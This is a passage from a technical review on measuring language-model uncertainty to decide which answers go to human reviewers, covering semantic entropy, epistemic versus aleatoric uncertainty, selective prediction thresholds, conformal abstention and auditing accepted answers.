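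Semantic entropy was near chance on six of the seven tasks, far below the 0.790 it scored in the original tests. The token score helped most on the finance and law questions, where an error could be a single wrong year in a date, which barely changes the meaning of an answer. The model's uncertainty can still show in the probability of that one token. On reading comprehension, the classifier relied mainly on the length of the answers, which may be a quirk of the task. The sets contain 30 to 200 questions, and on every task the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

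Token probabilities are less useful for finding errors when the model assigns high probability to its wrong answers too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The best score in that comparison, the entropy of the probabilities at the model's final layer, reached 0.686 and 0.732. These answers therefore still carry some signal about correctness, but sampling ten more answers to find it wastes compute.

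### Asking differently, or asking another model

Repeating a question word for word is a narrow test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. In two open models, at least one variant produced a right answer for 62% of the questions the model had first got wrong. This suggests that rephrasing would expose some errors that plain repetition misses, although repetition alone would have exposed some of the 62%.

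They then compared detectors on the errors that no variant corrected. They call these errors confabulations, the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues meant by the word. When the instructions did not mention uncertainty, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed these persistent errors about as often as the correctable ones (34% and 36%). When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", most persistent errors became admissions of uncertainty, and persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. The detectors missed an average of 50% of those that remained, but this figure is rough because the miss rate varied greatly between detectors.

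The same detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that openly expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because such answers are not hallucinations by their definition. It is less of a problem for oversight, since a question the model could not answer may well need a person. But it makes a detector look more useful than it is, because anyone can find these cases by reading the answer.

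A second model is more likely to find errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. They trained one probe on the first model's activations and another on the activations of a second model that was given the first model's answers. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the training and test questions came from different sets.

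In one comparison, a probe on only the second model's activations did better than a probe on the first model's (0.874 against 0.825). An organisation that buys access to a closed model might therefore run an open model over the closed model's answers and probe the open model instead. The advantage depends on the two models making different mistakes, which is less likely if they learned the same misconception from the same text.

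### Long answers and agents

In a long answer, one false statement can make the next ones look more certain. If a model invents a birthplace of Vienna for a little-known painter, every continuation starts from that claim, so repeated samples are likely to agree that she went to school in Austria. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, calls the effect on detectors "detector blindness". In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones.

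Chakrabarti reports scores only for false claims. If true claims score even lower, a detector could still rank the later errors above them. The result therefore shows that the signal is weaker for later errors, but not that a reviewer would miss them. It does suggest that a reviewer who finds a flagged claim should also check the claims after it, even those with low scores.

Agreement is also an imperfect guide for AI agents. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and counted the distinct sequences of steps they took. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks with at most two sequences and 41% to 65% on tasks with four or more. Much of the difference came from easy tasks, on which agents are both consistent and right. Consistency was least reliable on hard tasks, where a reviewer would most want help. The scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases on these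 tasks wrong. About 30% of the 52 were right answers in a form that the scoring did not recognise, so roughly 36 of the 61 were actually wrong.

### Reading the score as a reviewer

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes answers with low semantic entropy as "more trustworthy", which is right on average. It also says the method can be used as "a safety gate in clinical workflows", which is unsafe if it means that answers below the cut-off need no other check.

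An invented example shows the difference. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 40 of the errors are consistent. Of the 900 right answers, 700 have zero entropy and 200 vary a little:

| Semantic entropy | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 260 | 60 | 23% |
| Zero | 740 | 40 | 5.4% |

Answers that score above zero are worth reviewing because their error rate is more than twice the overall 10%. A score above zero does not prove an error, and some of the 200 right answers in this group may vary only because the question has several correct answers, not because the model doesn't know. Answers that score zero have roughly half the overall error rate, but they still include 40 errors, and no cut-off on this score can separate those from the 700 right answers in the same group. If a better model made only 60 errors and the same 40 were consistent,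 reviewers who read every flagged answer would see at most 20 of the 60.

Answers with zero entropy therefore need a check that does not rely on repeated answers from the same model. Where an error would be serious, the check can be a comparison with a trusted source or a different model. For the rest, reviewers can read a random sample of the accepted answers, which also gives an estimate of how many consistent errors are being accepted.

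## Which kind of uncertainty calls for a person

Who can help with an uncertain answer, if anyone can, depends on why the model is unsure. Semantic entropy can be equally high when a language model gives several birth years for an obscure scientist and when it names several animals that live in the desert, but only the birth year needs a person to check it.

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data or better training could in principle remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or from the world, and even a perfectly trained model would still have it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she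 puts the chance at 20% but has too little data to trust that figure, she also has epistemic uncertainty about the figure itself.

### Splitting the total

The standard way to measure the two kinds uses an ensemble, a set of K models that all fit the training data, such as copies trained from different random starting points. If p_k is the probability that model k gives to each answer, and p̄ is the average over the models, then

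$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

H is the entropy of the answers. I(y; θ), the mutual information between the answer y and the model θ, is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall if one knew which model gave it. It is zero when all the models agree and grows as they disagree more. The table applies the formula to a yes-or-no question and two models.

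| Model A's probability of "yes" | Model B's probability of "yes" | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The average probability is 50% in every row, so a reviewer who saw only that number could not tell the rows apart. Two models that both give 50% agree that the question is a toss-up, but if they are certain of opposite answers, they can't both be right, and a single fact would show which one is wrong.

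### Matching the doubt to an action

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, recommend that a model which lacks knowledge should abstain or consult an outside source, and that a model facing an ambiguous question should ask the user to clarify it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar line, with retrieval or deferral for a missing fact and clarification for an unclear request. Adding the cases where nobody has the answer, or where there are several, gives a fuller list:

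| Reason for the doubt | Example | Usual label | Useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact that others have | An obscure scientist's birth year | Epistemic | Look it up or ask someone who knows |
| Nobody has the fact yet | Whether an untested drug works in children | Epistemic | Gather data |
| The question has several meanings | "Who is the president of this country?" | Aleatoric | Ask the user what they meant |
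| Several answers are right | "Name an animal that lives in the desert" | Aleatoric | Give one, or a spread of answers |
| The outcome depends on chance | Whether it will rain tomorrow | Aleatoric | Report the probabilities |

### Aleatoric doubt that still needs a person

A reviewer can't call a fair coin better than a model can, so reviewing the model's guess adds nothing. This is the reason for the common advice to send people only the cases with epistemic uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) describes isolating epistemic uncertainty as central to decision making, because it shows when to trust a prediction. The advice works for coin flips but fails in at least three other situations.

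Ambiguous instructions are the clearest case of uncertainty that calls for a person. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to delete the old customer records, and "old" could mean the records from before 2020 or the ones in a format the company no longer uses. More training wouldn't reveal which she meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, but she can resolve it in one sentence. A reviewer would need to know her intentions to do the same.

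One reply is that this doubt is reducible, so it was never aleatoric. Tomov and colleagues take something like this view, and reserve "aleatoric" for ambiguity that no clarification can resolve. But if "epistemic" means any doubt that somebody can resolve, the advice is true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide which cases to send. Even Tomov and colleagues' example of irreducible ambiguity, which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, depends on who is answering. Several drugs are reasonable answers to the question as written, but a doctor who knows the patient's kidney function and other medicines can rule some of them out.

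Contested values are harder, because there may be no missing fact. If a platform's moderators split evenly on whether a satirical post breaks its hate-speech rule, a model trained on their decisions describes them correctly when it gives a 50% probability of a violation. Asking another moderator at random would only add one more vote. The platform still has to decide whether to leave the post up, and someone responsible for the rule should make that decision, knowing that the moderators disagreed.

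The third situation is an irreversible decision under a risk that nobody can reduce. If an operation has a 50% chance of success, the surgeon may have no better forecast than the model, but the patient has the right to decide whether to accept the risk. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant when the agent is forced to decide. The stakes do matter, but entropy doesn't measure them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) instead measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. If a wrong guess costs £10 in one even bet and £10,000 in another, both bets have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but their expected losses are £5 and £5,000.

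### Information or authority

Epistemic doubt does not always justify a review either, since the reviewer may know no more than the model. A better criterion is whether the reviewer has information or authority that the model lacks. The manager knows what she meant, the patient has authority over his own body, and the person responsible for the hate-speech rule has authority over how the platform applies it.

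In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) give a way to test whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks. They look for groups of cases that the algorithm's inputs do not distinguish, and test whether the expert's judgement does. They found that people could improve predictions on specific cases, which the method can identify in advance, even though the algorithms were often more accurate on average.

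A person who is less accurate than a model can still add information. Suppose 100 patients look identical to a model, and 30 of them are ill. The model calls them all healthy and is right 70 times. A cautious doctor examines them and calls 65 ill, including all 30 who are, so she is right only 65 times. But none of the 35 patients she clears is ill, and the rate of illness among the rest rises from 30% to 46%. If the next decision is whom to send for an expensive test, those 35 can skip it. Comparing average accuracy would miss this contribution. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the general point that an expert can perform much worse than a particular algorithm and still contribute information that no algorithm could extract from the available data.

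It also matters where the reviewer's information comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case that can be pictured as two hospitals. All the training data come from hospital A, where outcomes are coin flips. At hospital B the outcome is always the same, but the data from A don't show whether it is always "yes" or always "no". The model's uncertainty about B is 0.69 nats, all of it epistemic under the standard formula. One record from B would reduce this to zero, but a million more from A would leave it unchanged. A reviewer who has worked at B can therefore answer immediately, while one who has studied only the model's training records can't help, even though the uncertainty is epistemic in both cases.

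When a person reviews a decision because they have the right to make it, as a patient does with their own treatment, the review needs a measure of success other than accuracy. It may not improve accuracy at all, because the person was never expected to predict better than the model. An organisation that judged all its reviewers by the errors they correct would wrongly conclude that it should stop asking patients.

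### Separating the two in language models

If different kinds of uncertainty call for different actions, a system that chooses the action has to estimate each kind separately. Training an ensemble of large language models to do this is usually too expensive, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that no tractable estimator of the mutual information exists at that scale.

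Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, therefore kept one model and varied the question. Their method first has a language model write several clarified versions of the question, then samples answers to each version and groups the answers by meaning. If p_k is now the distribution of answers to clarification k, and c is the clarification, the formula becomes

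$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{I(y;c)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose the model gives one name with certainty when "this country" means France and another when it means the United States. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information, as it was for the two models that were certain of opposite answers. The mutual information was labeled epistemic in that case but is labeled aleatoric here, because it measures disagreement across whatever the researcher chose to vary, and its label depends on that choice. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty left after clarification is not epistemic in the traditional sense.

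The aleatoric term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real questions labeled for ambiguity, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. With the clarifications that came with the question set, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so a large part of the difficulty is finding the right interpretations.

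Another approach changes the prompt to see whether the model's answer changes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) used iterative prompting to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) cites two 2024 studies, one by Ahdritz and colleagues, which found that language models are more likely to copy information from the prompt when their epistemic uncertainty is high, but not when their aleatoric uncertainty is. If this holds generally, inserting a suggested answer could help distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that is choosing between several right answers. Tomov and colleagues caution that researchers have tested most methods for language models, including Abbasi-Yadkori's, almost exclusively on questions with one right answer, where there is no aleatoric uncertainty to separate.

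*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty from a single model. The combined estimate predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall, the epistemic estimate was near chance, a poor result for a measure of missing knowledge.

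### Tests of whether the estimates separate

The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they were practically the same. Some correlation is legitimate, because an image can be both unclear and unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) replaced the aleatoric estimate with the true value and still found a correlation of up to 0.45 with the epistemic estimates, far below the highest correlations between the two estimates. The estimates were less correlated when they came from different parts of the network.

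*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a clearer separation between the two kinds of uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate, the variance across an ensemble, tracked prediction errors, while its aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between human annotators, but only on datasets that recorded it. The separation seems to depend on giving each estimate its own source of information.

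Results for language models support the same conclusion. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) retested clarification ensembles and a related method on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two estimates had correlations of up to about 0.5. When they kept the questions and clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered, the aleatoric estimate's AUROC on AmbigQA changed by up to 0.042, although a measure of a question's ambiguity should not depend on which model answers it.

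Nahum and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's answers. A model that knows only one country's president may give that name under every clarification, which hides the ambiguity, while a model whose answers vary with trivial changes of wording makes a clear question look ambiguous. They therefore skipped the answers, grouped the clarifications by meaning and computed the entropy over the distinct interpretations. This significantly reduced the correlation with the epistemic estimate in 62% of 32 comparisons and never significantly increased it. It also used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens. But ambiguity was still difficult to detect. The method's AUROC averaged 0.633 across three question sets, against 0.609 for the better of the two answer-based methods. On AmbigQA, clarification ensembling with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.720, almost the same as Hou and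 colleagues' result with GPT-3.5, although the test conditions differed.

A single confidence score that doesn't separate kinds of uncertainty makes opposite mistakes on the two main kinds of aleatoric uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions, with one question that has a single answer, one that has several right answers and one that is too vague to answer. They tested 16 confidence scores on five models, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several answers. Stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262. The drop is partly due to how probability is divided among the right answers. If five answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly, each gets 20%, so a score based on token probabilities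 indicates doubt.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their answers looked more certain than ordinary wrong answers. A review queue sorted by these scores would put harmlessly varied answers near the front and misunderstood requests near the back. The vague questions were artificial, and none of the models was a reasoning model, so newer systems may ask more often. Still, the manager who wants old records deleted should not rely on a low confidence score to alert her to the ambiguity.

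Tomov and colleagues prove that a model's distribution over answers is not enough to determine its epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between that distribution and the true distribution of right answers. Suppose the model gives two answers 50% each. If both are right and equally common, the distance is zero. If only one is right, it is 0.69 nats. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it alone, including semantic entropy, can distinguish them. The researchers also built question sets with several right answers, estimating the true distribution from how often facts appear together in text, and found that existing methods performed near randomly on them. The proof does not cover methods that use other evidence, such as a search result, a probe or a question to the user.

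### Whether the distinction holds up

Some researchers think it is a mistake to divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a learner left with two possible models that predict opposite answers with certainty. Under one definition in use, epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the models that fit the data, so it is at its maximum here. Under another, it is how many models still fit, so it is close to zero because only two remain.

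The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the type of model. When a straight line is fitted to curved data, some definitions count the resulting errors as aleatoric because more data will not remove them, while others count them as epistemic because a model that can fit curves would. Uncertainty labelled irreducible may therefore reflect only the limits of the chosen model, and a person may have no difficulty with the case.

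Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many quantities, including the noise in the data, the model's own uncertainty and its actual accuracy. In their account, reducible uncertainty is well defined only after one has specified the loss, the method that learns from new data and the policy for gathering it. They also show that the mutual information in the standard formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that this estimate can be badly wrong even for very simple models. Young adds that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect the training procedure and fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

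The questions behind the distinction can still be useful despite both results. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds to Bickford Smith and colleagues by making comparison with outside evidence part of the measure of risk, rather than a separate check. In oversight, asking a reviewer is one way to gather that evidence, so whether a doubt is reducible depends partly on whom one asks. An organisation can learn which doubts its reviewers can reduce by recording, for each type of case, whether the reviewer's decision depended on something the model did not have.

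## Selective prediction and the choice of threshold

An organisation that has a confidence score and knows which doubts its reviewers can resolve still has to decide how low a score must be before a case goes to a person. The simplest rule is to apply the same threshold to every case. Researchers call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a character-recognition system as early as 1957.

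### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case on costs c. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Passing the case on costs c whatever the answer is. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

$$p < 1 - c$$

If a review costs £4 and a wrong answer costs £50, then c is 4/50 = 0.08 and the threshold is 0.92. Accepting an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of £2.50, less than the price of a review, so the answer should stand. At 80%, the expected cost is £10, so the review is worth paying for. If a wrong answer cost £1,000, the threshold would be 0.996 and both answers would go to a reviewer. An organisation whose errors vary this much in cost needs a different threshold for each kind of case. The value of c also has to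 include the cost of reviewers' mistakes as well as their time.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the rule accepts any answer with a probability above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters only near the threshold, where it matters a great deal. If answers that score 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the rule in the £50 example accepts answers that lose £7.50 each on average to save the £4 cost of a review.

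Chow's rule also requires someone to quantify how bad errors are. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this is often hard, for example with a car's autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead choose an acceptable error rate and see how many cases the model can decide without exceeding it.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows that trade-off for every possible threshold. To draw one, sort labelled cases by confidence, accept them one at a time from the top, and record the selective risk after each. Here are ten invented cases:

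| Confidence of the last case accepted | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.78 | Right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
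| 0.62 | Right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

An organisation that can accept a 15% error rate would set the threshold at 0.78, let the model decide seven cases and review the other three. The curve is jagged because there are only ten cases, and one confident error raises the risk at every lower threshold. With thousands of cases the curve is smoother, but confident errors still raise its left-hand end.

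Even a model that ranks its errors perfectly must defer some of its cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, cite a result by Kotte that a model with error rate μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its cases to reach a target error rate α. If the ranking is perfect, the withheld cases are all errors, so withholding a share x leaves an error rate of (μ − x)/(1 − x), and setting this equal to α gives the formula. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested was wrong 19% of the time, so reaching 5% requires deferring at least 0.14/0.95, or 15%, of its answers. Their probe deferred 38%, and the other 23 percentage points are due to its imperfect ranking.

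Error rates are comparable only at the same coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better at abstaining.

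Developers can also train a model to abstain, but the model then has a single coverage instead of a curve. Zhang and colleagues tested three such training methods on three models and three sets of factual questions. The best method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Its coverage barely changed when they retrained with different rewards for abstaining. They then trained the same starting models only for accuracy and put a threshold on a probe's score. At matched coverage, this approach had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, and the researchers were evaluating their own method, but an organisation can change a threshold in a minute, which it cannot do with trained abstention.

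### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to Chow's cost model. One maximises coverage while keeping selective risk below a target, and the other keeps coverage at a required level. For a review desk, the second means a fixed budget of review time, with reviewers reading the lowest-scoring cases until that time runs out. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this approach when the bottleneck is how quickly people can process cases.

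A fixed threshold and a fixed review budget give different results when the workload changes. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 cases a day, has time to review 100, and uses a threshold of 0.8 because about 100 cases usually score below it. One day a batch of unfamiliar forms arrives and 250 cases score below 0.8. With a fixed threshold, 150 cases wait or the reviewers hurry. With a fixed budget, the desk releases the model's answers to those 150 cases without review, and if 70% are right, it releases 45 extra errors. On an easy day, when only 40 cases score below 0.8, a fixed budget also sends reviewers 60 cases that the model probably got right.

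A fixed review budget requires only a good ranking of cases, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), notes that a ranking is often enough for a threshold too. But to apply the budget exactly, the system must rank the whole batch. If each case requires an answer at once, the system can't identify the day's 100 lowest-confidence cases in advance, so it has to estimate a threshold from earlier days.

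Chow's rule can show whether a budget is too small. If the last case that reviewers reach has a calibrated confidence of 0.7, the next case has about a 30% chance of being wrong. At £50 per error, leaving it unread costs about £15 on average, while reading it costs £4, so the desk should hire more reviewers.

### How a threshold gets a guarantee

A threshold that gave a 4% error rate on past cases may do worse on new ones. Chance is part of the reason, and the search for a threshold makes it worse, because someone who tries many thresholds tends to keep one that was lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure deals with both problems. It requires a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing the target, and then takes four steps:

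1. Collect m labelled cases that played no part in training the model or its confidence score.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k. Then compute an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

This makes b the error rate at which a sample would have k or fewer errors with probability δ.
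3. Correct for the number of thresholds tried. Repeated halving tries about log₂ m thresholds, or about 10 when m is 1,000, so each bound then uses δ/10 instead of δ. With δ = 5%, each bound fails with probability at most 0.5%, and the chance that any of the ten fails is at most 5%.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, use the one that accepts the most cases.

The next table works this through for 1,000 invented cases, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05.

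| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound for a single threshold | Bound corrected for ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 7 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Someone who looked only at the observed error rates would choose a threshold of 0.70. The uncorrected bound permits 0.80, and the corrected bound permits only 0.90, so the guarantee lowers coverage from 60% to 40%. With 10,000 labelled cases and the same error rates, the corrected bound at 0.70 would be about 4.7%, so that threshold would pass and the lost coverage would be recovered.

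The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network was right 93.5% of the time. With a target of 1% error and δ = 0.001, it kept 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of them. On a harder set with 100 classes, coverage was only 21% with a 2% target.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same approach to seven language models, with semantic entropy as the score. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 11.5% of all questions. With a 5% target error rate, it answered 72% of them and was wrong on 4.2% of its answers. For Vicuna-7B, an older model, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data and reported the target as unattainable. An organisation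 can learn from such a result that this model and this score can't support the error rate it wants, at least with the labels it has.

The experiments do not quite follow the proof, though. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds on a list that the user fixes in advance, but the experiments use δ undivided because they test thresholds in a set order. That is valid only if testing stops at the first failure, and the published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. With Vicuna-13B on a set of common-sense questions, only 14 of 100 splits gave a threshold for a 5% target, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. Splits with unusually few errors are the most likely to pass, and dividing δ is meant to correct for this.

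### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods need less arithmetic. They assume that the labelled cases and the next new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, used this assumption to bound the average of many kinds of loss, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the result to language models that can decline to answer. The loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. With n labelled cases, of which the model answers k wrongly at a given threshold, the procedure picks the lowest threshold for which

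$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the model getting the new case wrong. With 1,000 labelled cases and a target of 5%, the rule permits up to 49 wrong answers, so all three thresholds in the table of 1,000 cases would pass easily.

They pass because this weaker guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those on which the model abstained. A model that answered 200 of the 1,000 cases and got 49 wrong would meet the 5% target, although almost a quarter of its answers were wrong. An organisation that releases accepted answers unread usually cares about selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it should check which of the two rates a guarantee covers.

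The target is weaker because the proof needs a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. Wrong answers as a share of all cases meet this requirement, as the last column of the ten-case table shows, but selective risk can rise as well as fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property the true loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. Two newer papers try to overcome this limitation. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with a weaker one, that the procedure is stable when the data change slightly, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) targets the error rate among answered questions directly.

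The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the labelled sets that an organisation might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on finding polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so if the results were spread evenly around the average, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. An organisation that sets its threshold once gets the result of a single split. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the average guarantee implies only a very weak one for a single set. With a 5% target, it ensures only that the true rate has at most a 10% chance of reaching 50%. They also give stricter versions. For a threshold that will stay in place for months, a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's is the better choice.

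### Where the guarantees fail

These guarantees all assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of the routine cases it accepts and 12% of the unusual ones. If unusual cases make up a tenth of what it accepts when the threshold is set, the selective risk is 2.1%. If their share later grows to four-tenths, the risk rises to 5.4%, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of such a shift, including broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, and gradual drift in the data.

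The shift may not produce a low confidence score either. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't tell the possible answers apart, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers learn only how to tell answers apart, not how common a given input is, so they can be confident about kinds of input that were absent from their training data. Catching novel cases usually requires a separate detector that compares each input with the training data.

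The labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues studied models that translate questions into database queries written in SQL. A query usually counts as correct if it returns the right result on one database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. They used such labels to set a conformal threshold with a target error rate of 10%. Two SQL experts then reviewed the answers of two of the models and judged that the models had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of questions wrongly. The experts also rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed a stricter test on several databases. The mathematics was sound in each case, but it bounded the rate of failing an automatic test rather than the rate of wrong answers.

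A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a model accepts 900 cases from a common group with a 1% error rate and 100 from a rare group with a 25% error rate, 34 answers are wrong and the selective risk is 3.4%, which meets a 5% target. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen such gaps. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which the models were known to rely on shortcuts. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On CelebA, where the model classifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

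This happens because the models rely on shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those who haven't been treated yet. Because the model is confidently wrong where the shortcut fails, raising the threshold removes correct answers with low confidence and keeps the confident errors. When Jones and colleagues used models that had been trained to be similarly accurate in every group, abstention improved accuracy in all of them. That training requires group labels. Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires labels, including enough from the smallest group.

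### Auditing the accepted cases

None of these failures shows up in the review queue, because reviewers see only the low-scoring cases. A large enough random sample of the accepted cases can measure the error rate above the threshold.

The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate among accepted cases is p, the chance that 300 random cases contain no error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

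$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

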